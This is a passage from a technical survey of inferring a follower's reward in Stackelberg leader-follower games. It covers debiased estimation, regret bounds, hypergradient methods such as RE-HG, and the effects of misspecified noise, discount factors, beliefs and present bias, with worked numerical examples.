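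The correction uses the recorded choices to check the first-step estimate. In the two-step example, the total for always going left, with log ν as the reward, includes log 0.393 = −0.934. Suppose a smoothed estimate puts this probability at 0.35, which gives −1.050. The correction divides the share of followers who actually went left by the estimated probability, subtracts one, and adds the result:

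−1.050 + (0.393/0.35 − 1) = −0.927.

The error falls from 0.116 to 0.007 because the correction removes the first-order part of the error and leaves a remainder that depends on its square. For later steps, van der Laan and colleagues add a weighted average of the differences r + γV(s′) − Q. They don't square these differences, so using one sampled next state causes no bias.

The leader can then report a 95% confidence interval of the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This requires the error in log ν to shrink faster than one over the fourth root of the number of trajectories, a slower rate than ordinary regression achieves. The product of the errors in the estimated future values and the estimated weights must also be small enough. Every action must have a probability safely above zero in every state, and the leader must fit the first step on different trajectories from those it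 uses for the correction.

Van der Laan and colleagues tested the method on 300 simulated data sets at each of three sample sizes. With 10,000 trajectories, the correction reduced the bias in the value of a fixed policy from 0.082 to 0.014, and the intervals contained the true value 97% of the time. With 2,500 trajectories, it reduced the bias only from 0.046 to 0.036, though coverage was still 94%. When the follower chose a new policy after a change, coverage rose from 90% with 2,500 trajectories to 94% with 10,000.

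They also reanalysed the survey data on 2,104 couples that Hotz and Miller had used to study contraception. With γ = 0.95, removing sterilisation as an option would change discounted births per couple by −0.004, with an interval from −0.019 to 0.011. Most couples who would have chosen sterilisation would use temporary contraception instead. In a second data set, on 731 episodes of illness among employed people, ruling out doctor's visits in the first three days would reduce discounted visits by 0.225 per episode, with an interval from 0.197 to 0.253.

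In both applications, the estimated total reward rose when people lost an option. This doesn't mean they would be better off, because the total leaves out the entropy bonus or hidden shocks. If the myopic coffee buyer had to buy something, its average net value would rise from $1.58 to $1.73, but V, which includes the bonus, would fall from 2.41 to 2.31.

The intervals treat γ and any normalisation as known. In the illness data, van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. The estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor, at the start of an illness, was then 0.18 with γ = 0.9 and 0.86 with γ = 0.99. The interval around the second estimate, 0.35 to 1.37, excludes the first. The predicted change in doctor visits hardly depended on γ, so the leader can be more confident in that prediction than in the estimated reward.

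### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the leader needs | Computation | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz–Miller | Choice and transition probabilities, plus known features or an anchor reward | Linear equations once per policy, then a regression | Noisy choice probabilities, especially for rare actions |
| Aguirregabiria–Mira | The same | Several rounds of the same steps | Wrong transition probabilities, or rounds that don't converge |
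| GLADIUS | Recorded transitions and an anchor reward in every state | Gradient steps on two neural networks | A wrong anchor reward, or states with little data |
| IQ-Learn | Recorded transitions | Gradient steps on Q | Arbitrary levels of Q across states |
| Adversarial | Recorded transitions and a simulator | Repeated training of a policy and a classifier | Ambiguous rewards when transitions are uncertain or actions affect the reward |
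| van der Laan and colleagues | Recorded trajectories in which no action is too rare, and a normalisation for the reward itself | Several flexible regressions and a correction | A wrong γ or normalisation, which the intervals ignore |

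## What can a leader guarantee when it must act while still learning the follower's reward?

A leader often has to choose a policy before its estimate of the follower's reward is precise. Chen and colleagues prove limits on how much a leader can lose while it learns about a farsighted follower, but their algorithms would need too much computation for most problems. Kusaka and colleagues improve the leader's policy in small steps. Their method runs on a single workstation, but its guarantees are weaker.

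### How errors about the follower become losses

Let J(π) be the leader's true expected total reward from policy π, and J̃(π) the leader's forecast of it. Chen and colleagues bound the error in this forecast by the sum of two parts. One is the leader's Bellman error, which comes from mistakes about its own rewards and about which state comes next. The other comes from mistakes about the follower's choices:

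H × Σ_h E[ Σ_b |ν̃_h(b|s) − ν_h(b|s)| ],

where H is the number of steps and ν̃ is the predicted policy. The factor H is there because one wrongly predicted action can affect everything the leader earns in the rest of the game.

In the two-step example, suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower chooses L, and is considering letting R lead to x or y with equal chance. A leader that uses the reward log ν predicts that the follower will choose L 39.3% of the time, when the true figure is 57.0%. Its Bellman error is zero because it knows its own rewards and the transition probabilities. The probabilities of L and R are each off by 0.177, which sums to 0.354, so the bound is 2 × 0.354 = 0.71. The forecast error is only 0.177, but the bound is larger because it must hold for any rewards the leader might have.

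The next step is to trace the wrong choice probabilities back to the wrong reward. At each step, the leader's model makes an error of

e = (r̃ − r) + γ Σ_s′ (P̃ − P) Ṽ(s′),

where r̃, P̃ and Ṽ are the model's reward, transition probabilities and state value. The follower's choice at a given step depends on the discounted total of these errors after each action, compared with the average over all its actions. If this difference is small, the error in the choice probabilities is roughly η times as large, plus a remainder that depends on its square.

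In the two-step example, the alternative reward pays 1.434 more than the true reward for R and 1.434 less for both actions in y. Under the old policy, these errors cancel after R, so the predicted choices are right. If a new policy makes R lead to y only half the time, the errors add up to 1.434 − 0.717 = 0.717, and the predicted log-odds of going left are too low by that amount (−0.434 instead of 0.283).

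### One likelihood for choices, transitions and rewards

Because a farsighted follower's choices depend on the transition probabilities as well as on its reward, Chen and colleagues estimate everything together. A candidate model M specifies the follower's reward, the transition probabilities and the leader's own reward. Its score at step h, summed over the recorded episodes i, is

Σ_i [ η(Q_M(s_i,b_i) − V_M(s_i)) + log P_M(s′_i|s_i,a_i,b_i) − (u_i − u_M(s_i,a_i,b_i))² ].

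The three terms measure how well the model fits the follower's choice, the next state and the leader's reward. Q_M and V_M are the follower's values under the model and the policy announced in that episode. (The paper's formula for past records has a minus sign before log P, which appears to be a misprint, since it would favour models that make the observed transitions unlikely.)

The transition term can rule out models that the choices alone cannot. In the earlier example, a leader that wrongly believed R leads to y only 80% of the time could still match the follower's choices by setting the reward for L to 0.71. In the joint score, this model loses 0.22 each time the follower takes R and arrives in y.

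The leader keeps every model whose score is within β of the best score at every step. The guarantee requires β to be at least 9 log(3e²HTN/δ), where H is the number of steps per episode, T is the number of episodes, N is roughly the number of candidate models and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 1,000 candidates, 2,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, β is about 192 in the two-step example. The leader would therefore keep the 80% model until the follower had moved from R to y about 860 times. Ordinarily, 20 such moves in a row would be enough to doubt the model, under which that run has a probability of about 1%.

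### Planning for the worst model or the best

If the leader chooses policy π̂ when π* is the best one, its loss is

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J̃(π*)] + [J̃(π*) − J̃(π̂)] + [J̃(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket can't be positive if the leader picks the policy with the highest forecast. A leader that relies on a single estimate can still lose by underrating the best policy or overrating the one it picks.

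As with a myopic follower, Chen and colleagues have the leader plan for the least favourable model in the set when it has only past records, and for the most favourable one when it can keep trying policies. As long as the true model is in the set, a pessimistic leader never overrates a policy, so the last bracket can't be positive. Only the error about π* remains, so the records have to cover the situations that arise under π* but don't have to cover those that arise under every other policy.

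An optimistic leader never underestimates the value of π*, so any loss comes from overestimating the value of the policy it is about to use. The next episode provides data on that policy.

Suppose the leader in the two-step example has only used the policy under which R leads to y, and knows that R's reward is between −0.5 and 0.5. It wants more followers to go left. It can either make R lead to x or y with equal chance, or arrange for a third party to pay the follower 0.5 for going left. The models that fit the data all predict that 52% of followers will go left with the payment, but their predictions for the change to R range from 51% to 63%. A pessimistic leader therefore chooses the payment, while an optimistic one changes R. The true share after the change is 57%, so the optimist does better here. If it had been 51%, the optimist's share would have been about one percentage point lower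 than with the payment until it used the new data to correct its model.

### The loss bound, term by term

The leader's regret is its total loss over T episodes compared with always using π*. For the optimistic algorithm, Chen and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, it is at most

H²√(D₁βT) + (1 + ηB) h H²√(D₂βT) + H² K D₃ β log T.

- **H²√(D₁βT)** comes from the leader's errors about its own rewards and the transitions. D₁ is an eluder dimension, which measures how many times a model can fit all past data and still be noticeably wrong about the next situation.
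- **(1 + ηB) h H²√(D₂βT)** comes from errors about the follower's choices. B limits the size of the follower's Q and V, and h = (1 − γ^H)/(1 − γ) is the follower's effective horizon, which is 1 for a myopic follower and H for one with γ = 1.
- **H² K D₃ β log T** comes from the squared remainder. K contains powers of exp(ηB) that increase with the number of steps.

In a game with d features and linear rewards and transitions, D₁ and D₃ are at most proportional to d, and D₂ is at most proportional to Hd. The two square-root terms depend only polynomially on η and the horizon. If these terms dominate, the average loss per episode halves each time the number of episodes quadruples.

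The square-root terms may take a very long time to dominate. In the two-step example, where B has to be at least 2.63, the formula for K gives about 10³², leaving aside an unspecified constant. The square-root terms would then overtake the log T term only after more than 10⁶⁰ episodes. Until then, the theorem's bound is weaker than the trivial one, that a leader can't lose more than the total reward available in the game. Chen and colleagues describe the factor as exponential in ηH and note that it dominates when data are scarce. Their definitions imply even faster growth for a patient follower, because B also rises with the horizon.

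The optimistic algorithm may do far better in practice than this bound guarantees, but the bound, like the myopic theorems, is little help in working out how many episodes a leader needs.

The bound for past records also has three parts, each with a coefficient that compares the size of a model's errors under π* and under the recorded policies. If a wrong model fits the record perfectly but fails under π*, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless. The alternative reward above would be such a model. Chen and colleagues exclude it by constraining the rewards, but their constraint also excludes the true reward in this example.

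### Few episodes can still mean a great deal of computation

These theorems concern statistical efficiency, meaning how many episodes the leader needs. They don't limit the computation between episodes, which includes a search over all policies and all models in the confidence set. Chen and colleagues claim computational efficiency only for linear games with myopic followers, and they report no experiments.

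A myopic follower also makes the leader's planning easier. The follower's response at each step depends only on the leader's policy at that step, so the leader can find its best policy by working backwards from the last step. This doesn't work with a farsighted follower, because the policy the leader announces for later steps changes what the follower does now.

Suppose going left is worth 5 to the leader in the two-step example, and the leader can promise to pay 1 to any follower that reaches x. The promise raises the share of followers going left from 39% to 64%, and the leader's expected earnings from 1.97 to 2.55. A leader that worked backwards would never offer the payment, because it is a pure loss once the follower is in x.

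The same example shows why the leader can't just take turns with the follower. *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (He, Liu and Chen, 2025) uses a procedure in which the follower and leader alternate, each finding its best response to the other's current policy, so the leader doesn't need to know the follower's reward. The procedure settles on a single outcome if neither side reacts too strongly to the other. But a leader that treats the 39% as fixed counts the payment in x only as a cost, so it never makes the promise. To account for the benefit, it has to predict how the follower will change.

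### Improving the policy by gradient steps

A leader that can't search all policies can start from one policy and repeatedly make small improvements. The gradient of its total reward has two parts:

∇J = direct effect + η E[ Σ_t γ_L^t G(s_t,b_t) ∇Q(s_t,b_t) ].

The direct effect is what the leader would gain if the follower didn't react. Kusaka and colleagues call the other part the influence term. In it, γ_L is the leader's discount factor, G(s,b) is how much better action b is for the leader than the follower's average choice, and ∇Q is the effect of the policy change on the follower's action value. The influence term is positive if the change makes the follower favour actions that are good for the leader.

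For instance, let q again be the probability that R leads to y, and suppose the leader earns 1 when the follower goes left. At q = 1, G is 0.607 for L and −0.393 for R. Raising q changes only Q(R), which rises at the rate of 1.434 found earlier. The gradient is therefore 0.607 × (−0.393) × 1.434 = −0.34, so the leader should lower q.

The formula comes from Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*. An earlier method, HPGD, compares the follower's ∇Q with its average over all actions in the same state. To estimate that average, the leader needs several records that start from the same state with different actions, or a simulator that can start anywhere. Kudo and colleagues subtract the average from the leader's side instead, which gives the same expected gradient because

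E[X(Y − E[Y])] = E[(X − E[X])Y].

The experiment used a grid of 104 cells, with only 100 trajectories for each update. The versions of HPGD without a simulator generally did worse as η rose from 200 to 1,000, because a more rational follower rarely tries two actions in the same cell. The new method did better than all the alternatives.

Kudo and colleagues also used a small game to show why the influence term matters. The leader gets a reward of 1 each time the follower moves from state S to state A, so it would like to send the follower back to S to make that move again. But the follower loses 1 when it is sent back and gains 2 when it is sent on to a third state. With the new method, the leader sent the follower on about 53% of the time, and the follower almost always kept choosing A. Leaders that ignored the influence term sent it on only about 40% of the time, and the follower then chose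 A 47% of the time.

All these methods need information that a leader trying to infer a reward doesn't have:

| Method | Needs the follower's reward? | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| PARL (2024) | Yes | Exact gradients, including second derivatives |
| PBRL (2024) | Yes | Exact gradients |
| HPGD (2024) and SoBiRL (2025) | Yes | Repeated visits to the same state |
| BC-HG, from Kudo and colleagues | Yes | The follower's policy and state values |
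| RE-HG, from Kusaka and colleagues | No | Known reward features, and a transition model or simulator |

### How potential shaping biases the gradient

The leader could use an estimate of the follower's reward, but potential shaping can distort the state values that ∇Q depends on. This can bias the gradient and even reverse its sign.

In the two-step example, one reward that fits the choices at q = 1 makes x worth 1 more to the follower than y. With this reward, the leader would compute a gradient of +0.24 instead of −0.34 and raise q when it should lower it. More episodes at q = 1 wouldn't correct the sign.

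Kusaka and colleagues solve this by using the leader's own updates. Each update puts the follower in a new environment, which is the kind of data that can identify the reward. Their method, RE-HG, repeats these steps:

1. Announce a policy and wait for the follower to settle on its response.
2. Record the follower's choices and estimate its reward weights, θ_k, by inverse reinforcement learning.
3. Combine this estimate with those from earlier policies.
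4. Use the combined reward to calculate the follower's values and the leader's gradient.
5. Change the policy slightly in the direction of the gradient.

For step 3, let C_k be the average covariance of F, the follower's expected future features, under policy k. If changing the weights in some direction doesn't affect the follower's choices under that policy, C_k is zero in that direction. The combined estimate θ solves

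(Σ_k C_k) θ = Σ_k C_k θ_k,

which uses only the part of each estimate that its own data determine.

Suppose the leader in the two-step example doesn't know the reward ρ for R or the amount μ added to both actions in y. The true value of both is zero. At q = 1, the leader can learn from the follower's choices only that ρ + μ = 0, so it might estimate ρ = 1.43 and μ = −1.43. At q = 0.5, it can learn only that ρ + μ/2 = 0, so it might estimate ρ = 1 and μ = −2. The two equations together have only one solution, ρ = μ = 0, but averaging the two estimates would give the wrong values.

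In general, Kusaka and colleagues prove that the combined estimate is correct up to a constant reward, which doesn't affect the gradient, if the sum of the C_k has full rank except in the direction corresponding to that constant. They also prove that any remaining error in the gradient is at most proportional to the error in the weights.

The leader's updates don't always satisfy the rank condition, for example when the follower can't influence part of the state. Gradient methods also usually change the policy in small steps, each of which reveals little about the reward, so learning it precisely may take many steps.

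With finite data, random errors make C_k slightly positive even in directions where the choices carry no information. Kusaka and colleagues therefore split each C_k into its independent directions, give a weight of one to those whose variance exceeds a threshold, and drop the rest. They prove that the resulting estimate converges if the estimates from different policies are independent and unbiased. In practice, these estimates aren't independent, because each policy depends on earlier estimates. A second proof allows for this dependence, but it applies to a variant that chooses the directions using earlier or separate data, not to the algorithm they ran.

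### Three experiments

Kusaka and colleagues compared RE-HG with an "Oracle" that is given the follower's reward and the transition probabilities, and with a leader that ignores the influence term. All the followers were simulated.

The first experiment used a three-state game with η = 4, similar to the small game of Kudo and colleagues. The leader receives a reward of 1 when the follower moves from S₀ to S₁. It can then force the follower back to S₀, which reduces the follower's reward by 1. The follower prefers to continue to S₂, which gives it a reward of 1. The leader that ignored the influence term learned to force the follower back nearly every time, so the follower avoided S₁ and the leader's reward fell sharply. RE-HG and the Oracle both learned to let the follower continue to S₂.

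The estimated reward in this game correlated only weakly with the true one because the follower rarely visited some states, but the leader's gradient still pointed in nearly the right direction. Kusaka and colleagues also tried estimating one reward jointly from all the environments, as Cao and colleagues had proposed. With known transition probabilities, this gave the leader an average return of 21.46, compared with 20.75 for RE-HG.

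The second experiment was about heating and cooling a building with eight zones. The follower controls four heating and cooling units and wants to keep the temperatures on target, with η = 10. The leader sets the insulation and airflow, 16 numbers in all, and wants even temperatures at low cost. The follower cares most about one office that has no unit of its own, so it has to regulate that office through the neighbouring zones. The results were averages over five runs for most methods, and a return closer to zero is better:

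| Leader's method | Return |
|---|---|
| RE-HG | −129.6 |
| Ignoring the influence term | −153.2 |
| Oracle with a smaller influence term | −154.2 at best |
| Oracle with other learning rates | −170.5 at best |
| Oracle with a limit on the gradient's size | −171.1 at best |

A version of RE-HG that estimated the reward only once, at the start, did clearly worse than the full method. Its gradients reached a size of about 10 million, versus about 10 for the full method.

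In the third experiment, with η = 100, the follower tries to bring a moving object to rest at position 0, while the leader pushes it towards −0.8. Over three runs, RE-HG did about as well as the Oracle and was more stable than the leader that ignored the influence term. For most of training, its estimated reward and gradient direction agreed almost perfectly with the true ones.

### Why RE-HG beat a leader that knew the reward

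RE-HG did better in the building than the Oracle, a leader with the exact gradient, because the Oracle got stuck at a poor local optimum. The follower's penalty for temperature errors was 300 times as high in its favourite office as in the corridors, which made the influence term so large that it overwhelmed the direct effect and led the Oracle to that optimum. Kusaka and colleagues stress that RE-HG's advantage didn't come from a more accurate gradient. When they reduced the penalty for that office from 30 to 20 or 10, the Oracle did much better.

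RE-HG avoided the problem because it drops directions in which the data vary little. Its estimated weights ranged only from 0.2 to 3.2, while the true penalties on temperature ranged from 0.1 to 30. The smaller weights kept the influence term small enough for the leader to take its own costs into account. Shrinking the Oracle's whole influence term by a fixed factor helped a little but couldn't reproduce RE-HG's effect, because RE-HG reduces some directions more than others.

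Another test supports this explanation. When Kusaka and colleagues fixed the three largest weights at their true values, RE-HG's return fell from −129.6 to −141.4. More accurate weights made the result worse, so the advantage must have come from the smoothing. A leader shouldn't use these weights to judge how much the follower cares about each room, even though they led to a good policy.

The Oracle is also a weak benchmark in this experiment, since it did worse than a leader that ignored the follower's response. RE-HG roughly matched the Oracle in the other two experiments and in an easier version of the building with four zones, and those results are better evidence about its accuracy.

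### Imperfect followers and wrong features

RE-HG assumes that the follower has found its exact quantal response before the leader records the follower's choices. Kusaka and colleagues tested two kinds of follower that had not found it, both in the eight-zone building.

One follower, called myopic although it still plans ahead, stopped its planning calculation after 12 to 30 rounds. Its response differed noticeably from the exact response only at the start of training, and the leader's return stayed at about −128.

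The other follower always reacted between 5% and 35% less strongly than it should. With RE-HG, the leader's return was −123.3 at the smallest reduction and −99.7 at the largest, while the Oracle's stayed between −152 and −154. The comparison favours RE-HG because it fits a reward to the follower's behaviour, whereas the Oracle assumes a perfect response to the true reward. The improvement at larger reductions probably doesn't mean that RE-HG learned better from a worse follower. The energy used by the heating and cooling units also lowers the leader's return, and a follower that reacts less uses less energy.

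Giving the leader's model the wrong features did little harm in the same building. The return stayed between −128.4 and −129.5 when the model left out interactions between zones that affected the follower's reward, and it was about −131 when the model included irrelevant interactions. The smoothing accounts for much of RE-HG's success here, so we can't tell from these tests how well RE-HG would perform in a problem where the exact size of the weights matters.

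### What the gradient method leaves open

Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge that their theory requires an optimal follower and a reward linear in known features. Noise in the estimated reward passes directly into the leader's gradient, and they regard stabilising the influence term as an open problem. The leader also needs a transition model or a simulator to predict how a follower with the estimated reward would respond. They suggest that methods that learn from past records alone could remove this requirement.

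Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this method doesn't limit how much the leader loses while it learns. Even a perfect gradient can lead to a policy that is only locally best, as it did for the Oracle. The method also requires many policy changes. In the eight-zone building, the leader changed its policy 500 times and recorded 100 episodes after each change, and the follower had to adapt fully every time. That is feasible in a simulation, but a real landlord couldn't change a building's insulation 500 times to learn what its occupants want.

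## What if the follower does not behave as the model assumes?

The leader's estimates so far assume that it knows how the follower turns rewards into choices: how noisy the follower's choices are, how patient it is, what it expects to happen next, and whether it takes the leader's policy as given. If the leader is wrong about one of these, it can usually still find a reward that fits the choices, but that reward will be distorted to compensate for the mistake. Some mistakes have little effect on the leader's predictions, while others can reverse them.

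### If the leader does not know η

The leader can infer only the product of η and the reward from the follower's choices, so it can't distinguish a noisy follower with strong preferences from a precise one with weak preferences. In the two-step example, changing where R leads wouldn't help, because the two followers' choices would match under the new policy too.

The leader can find η if it changes the reward by an amount it knows. When the shop raises the price of the large bag from $8 to $9, the myopic buyer's log-odds of choosing it over nothing fall from 2 to 1. The $1 increase lowers the log-odds by 1, so η is 1 per dollar.

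Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, study a case without such a known amount. Two players both choose by quantal response, and one player's gain is the other's loss. If the payoff is a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ, the logit formula gives

X θ = y / η,

where y holds the log ratios of the players' choice probabilities and X holds the matching differences in features, averaged over the opponent's choices. Multiplying θ by any number and dividing η by the same number leaves the equation true. To rule this out, Virk and colleagues assume that they know the length of θ (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) and set it to 1. They then proceed as follows:

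1. Estimate the choice probabilities by counting, and use them to build X and y.
2. Regress y on X by least squares, which gives an estimate of ηθ.
3. Take the length of this estimate as η, and divide by it to get θ.

The data determine both unknowns exactly when the columns of X are independent and the players don't choose uniformly at random. With N observations, the errors in θ and η shrink as 1/√N, provided no action is too rare. In simulations with ten actions per player, five features, 10,000 observations and a true η of 0.5, the average errors in θ were:

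| Method | Error in θ |
|---|---|
| η estimated, length of θ known | 0.124 |
| η correctly assumed to be 0.5 | 0.140 |
| η wrongly assumed to be 1 | 0.503 |
| η wrongly assumed to be 0.25 | 1.045 |

The two large errors are almost exactly what a wrong scale alone would produce. Assuming twice the true η halves a vector of length 1, and assuming half the true η doubles it. All four rows use the same regression, so the relative importance of the features is the same in each. The new method did slightly better than the one with the correct η because it was given the exact length of θ, which a real leader is no more likely to know than η. When Virk and colleagues gave the new method a length that was wrong by up to a factor of ten, its estimate of 1/η was wrong by the same factor, but the estimated direction of θ stayed accurate.

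The method extends to games with several states by assuming that Q, and not just the reward, is a weighted sum of known features. This implicitly fixes the level of Q in each state, because the columns of X can't be independent if some feature adds the same amount to every action. The assumption therefore resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping, while a separate assumption fixes the scale.

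### If the leader does not know γ

Researchers often fix the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) examines when the data can determine it instead. This requires an exclusion restriction, meaning two situations that offer the follower the same immediate reward but different futures. Any difference in its choices between the two must then come from planning.

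In the two-step example, suppose the follower sometimes starts where R leads to y and sometimes where R leads to x or y with equal chance. The leader knows that R, one action in x and the worse action in y all pay zero, and that L pays the same at both starting points. The log-odds of going left are −0.434 in one case and 0.283 in the other, a difference of 0.717. A follower with discount factor γ would show a difference of

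γ × ½ × (V(y) − V(x)).

The leader can calculate the state values from how often the follower takes the zero-reward actions, as in the section on extra assumptions. This gives V(y) − V(x) = 1.434, so γ = 0.717/0.717 = 1. If the difference in log-odds had been 1, γ would have had to be 1.39, and the leader would have known that one of its assumptions was false.

In longer games, the later values themselves depend on γ. Suppose action b has the same immediate reward in states s₁ and s₂, and the reference action J always pays zero. With η = 1, the difference in the log-odds of b over J between the two states equals

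γ [P_b(s₁) − P_J(s₁) − P_b(s₂) + P_J(s₂)] (I − γP_J)⁻¹ m,

where P_b(s) lists the chances of each next state and m(s) = −log ν(J|s). Everything here except γ comes from the data, but the equation can have more than one solution. Abbring and Daljord give an example with three states and two actions in which γ = 0.34 and γ = 0.95 both fit perfectly. The follower could care little about a large difference in future values or a lot about a small one.

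They prove that, apart from values close to 1, only finitely many discount factors can fit. The result requires either that the follower's choices differ between the two situations or that a nearly myopic follower would have some future difference to respond to. If taking J n times in a row erases the effect of the follower's first choice, at most n discount factors can fit. Replacing a coffee grinder erases the past in one step, so a supplier with a valid exclusion restriction could find the café's γ exactly.

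Abbring and Daljord, for example, describe a study by Rossi in which customers collecting loyalty points at petrol stations bought more often as they got closer to a reward. If points don't affect the pleasure of buying petrol today, the increase is evidence that customers were planning ahead.

Even with the restriction, the leader needs to know the reference rewards. If the worse action in y has a reward of −1 and the better one has a reward of 1, V(y) − V(x) is only 0.434, and a follower with γ = 1 changes its log-odds by 0.217. A leader that still assumes the worse action has a reward of 0 then infers that γ is 0.30, mistaking a patient follower for an impatient one.

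### How much harm a wrong γ does

In the original example, a leader that knows the other rewards but assumes γ = 0.9 instead of 1 estimates the reward for L as 0.86 instead of 1. The error is the mistake in γ multiplied by V(y) − V(x), so it can be much larger if states differ more in value. Suppose R gave a reward of 100 and both actions in y gave 100 less than before. The follower's choices would be the same, but a leader that assumed γ = 0.99 would estimate the reward for L as 1.99.

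Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a wrong γ can change which policies the inferred reward ranks as best. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that a nearly correct γ does not guarantee nearly correct rankings, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the mistake in γ, for some rewards the inferred reward is at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one, which they describe as very large. The same is true of mistakes in the transition probabilities.

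These are worst cases over all possible rewards, including ones with enormous potential shaping, like the 100 above. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards might restore a guarantee. A leader can use the multiplication above to bound the error if it has good reason to think that state values differ by only a few units, but not if it knows nothing about them.

### Present bias

People often prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. No single discount factor γ explains both choices. A common alternative model multiplies all future rewards by an extra factor ω, between 0 and 1. The follower then discounts tomorrow's reward by ωγ relative to today's, but each later day's reward by γ relative to the day before.

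*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) studies followers that foresee their own future bias. With two exclusion restrictions, only a finite number of pairs (ω, γ) usually fit the data. However, the paper's simulations of a three-period game gave precise estimates of the product ωγ but not of either factor alone, because the two enter the equations almost interchangeably. In the two-step example, only the product appears.

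Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for a willingness to restrict one's own future choices, which is a more specific sign of present bias. A follower without present bias would never be willing to remove one of its later actions, since V falls whenever an action is removed. A leader could therefore offer a way to restrict later choices, such as a savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal, and see which followers take it.

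### If the follower has mistaken beliefs

The follower plans with the transition probabilities it believes in, which may not be the true ones. In the two-step example, a follower that goes left 39.3% of the time could have any of these combinations of belief and reward:

| Believed chance that R leads to y | Reward for L |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.28 |
| 0% | −0.43 |

The follower may go right because it expects to reach y or because it dislikes L. Unless the leader assumes that the follower's beliefs are correct, it can put any beliefs and any state values into the reward formula from the section on identification and get a reward that fits perfectly.

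Beliefs are also easy to confuse with patience. A follower that assigns L a reward of 1 and believes only 80% of the leader's announced chance of reaching y goes left 46% of the time, as does a follower with correct beliefs and γ = 0.8. Both would respond identically to any other announced chance, so the leader can set its policy without knowing which follower it faces. But they would respond differently to information. If the leader convinced the doubtful follower that R always leads to y, the share going left would fall to 39%, whereas the impatient follower's behavior would not change. Observing how followers respond to such information, or asking them what they expect, can separate beliefs from tastes.

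Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that you can't recover both a reward and a model of behaviour from a single data set by preferring the simplest combination of the two.

The follower may also be unaware of some of its options. A coffee buyer who hasn't noticed the small bag buys a large one 88% of the time and nothing otherwise. A shop that assumes the buyer saw all three options concludes that the buyer places almost no value on the small bag, and the shop's estimate falls further as it records more purchases. Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues found that such mistakes about the available choices were catastrophic in some cases.

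### When mistakes don't follow the logit formula

Quantal response assumes that expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. People also make slips that have nothing to do with cost, such as pressing the wrong button. Suppose a buyer prefers dark roast to light by 50 cents but picks a roast at random 2% of the time. The shop knows the buyer's η and fits the ordinary model:

| η | Share choosing dark without slips | Share with slips | Inferred preference |
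|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73.1% | 72.6% | $0.49 |
| 20 | 99.995% | 99.0% | $0.23 |

The slips barely affect the estimate for the noisier buyer, but they cut it by more than half for the nearly rational one. Under the model, that buyer would choose light roast about once in 22,000 purchases. If the buyer chooses it once in a hundred, the model can explain this only by a weaker preference.

Skalse and Abate (2022) study which departures from the model are harmless even with unlimited data. The answer depends on what the leader needs the reward for. If the leader only needs to know the follower's best policy, it can use a version of the logit model that applies the logit formula to the Q of a perfect optimiser. This version works as long as the follower takes the best action more often than any other in each state, as both buyers in the table do.

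That result doesn't cover the soft Bellman follower, which values having many options. If x had ten actions that each gave zero reward, and L and R also gave zero reward, V(x) would be log 10 = 2.30, compared with 2.13 for y. The follower would go left 54% of the time, although the largest reward is on the right. So its most frequent action need not be the one that leads to the most reward.

Both versions guarantee the correct ranking of all policies when η is wrong, but not under any other departure from the model. This guarantee holds only if the leader infers the whole reward from behaviour. If the leader adds a known price change to the inferred reward, a wrong η can make the ranking wrong, as the coffee shop's prices showed. A model that assumes perfect optimisation can't guarantee even the correct best policies under any departure.

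The 2024 paper adds that even a tiny departure from the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Under any continuous model of behaviour, including quantal response, two followers can have almost identical policies but rank the options in opposite orders. For example, if one buyer prefers dark roast by a cent and another prefers light by a cent, both with η = 1, they choose dark 50.25% and 49.75% of the time. A slight disturbance to these rates is enough to make one buyer look like the other.

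This example also shows why the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. The distance measure rescales every reward to the same size, so a one-cent preference counts as much as a $100 one. The shop loses very little by confusing these two buyers. The danger is greater when the stakes are high but choices are still close to random. With η = 0.01 per dollar, the same half a percentage point separates a buyer who prefers one option by a dollar from a buyer who prefers the other by a dollar.

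Skalse and Abate describe an earlier analysis in which Hong and colleagues measured the ordinary distance between rewards and assumed that one reward fits best. Many of the results also assume "strong log-concavity", meaning that the likelihood curves downwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Skalse and Abate object that rewards with opposite rankings can be a small ordinary distance apart, and that the analysis doesn't establish when the curvature condition holds.

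Curvature is useful to a leader with a particular data set, though, because the error in the estimate is roughly the disturbance to the slope of the log-likelihood divided by the curvature. In the two-roast example with η = 2, the curvature is 0.79 per choice. If something other than taste raised the share choosing dark from 73.1% to 75%, the slope would change by 2 × 0.019 = 0.038, and the estimated preference would rise by 0.038/0.79, or about 5 cents. With η = 20, the curvature is 0.02, which is why rare slips had such a large effect. The leader can therefore use the curvature, which it also needs for standard errors, to see where the choice of model matters most.

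How far real people depart from these models is an empirical question that worst-case theorems can't settle. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models. In the building simulations of Kusaka and colleagues, a follower that reacted too weakly did little harm to the leader's policy, though the follower still had the right general form.

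### If the follower tries to mislead the leader

A farsighted follower plans within an episode and takes the announced policy as given. A follower that returns for many episodes may also notice that the leader is learning and choose its actions to influence the leader's later policies. Even a follower whose episodes last only one step can do this.

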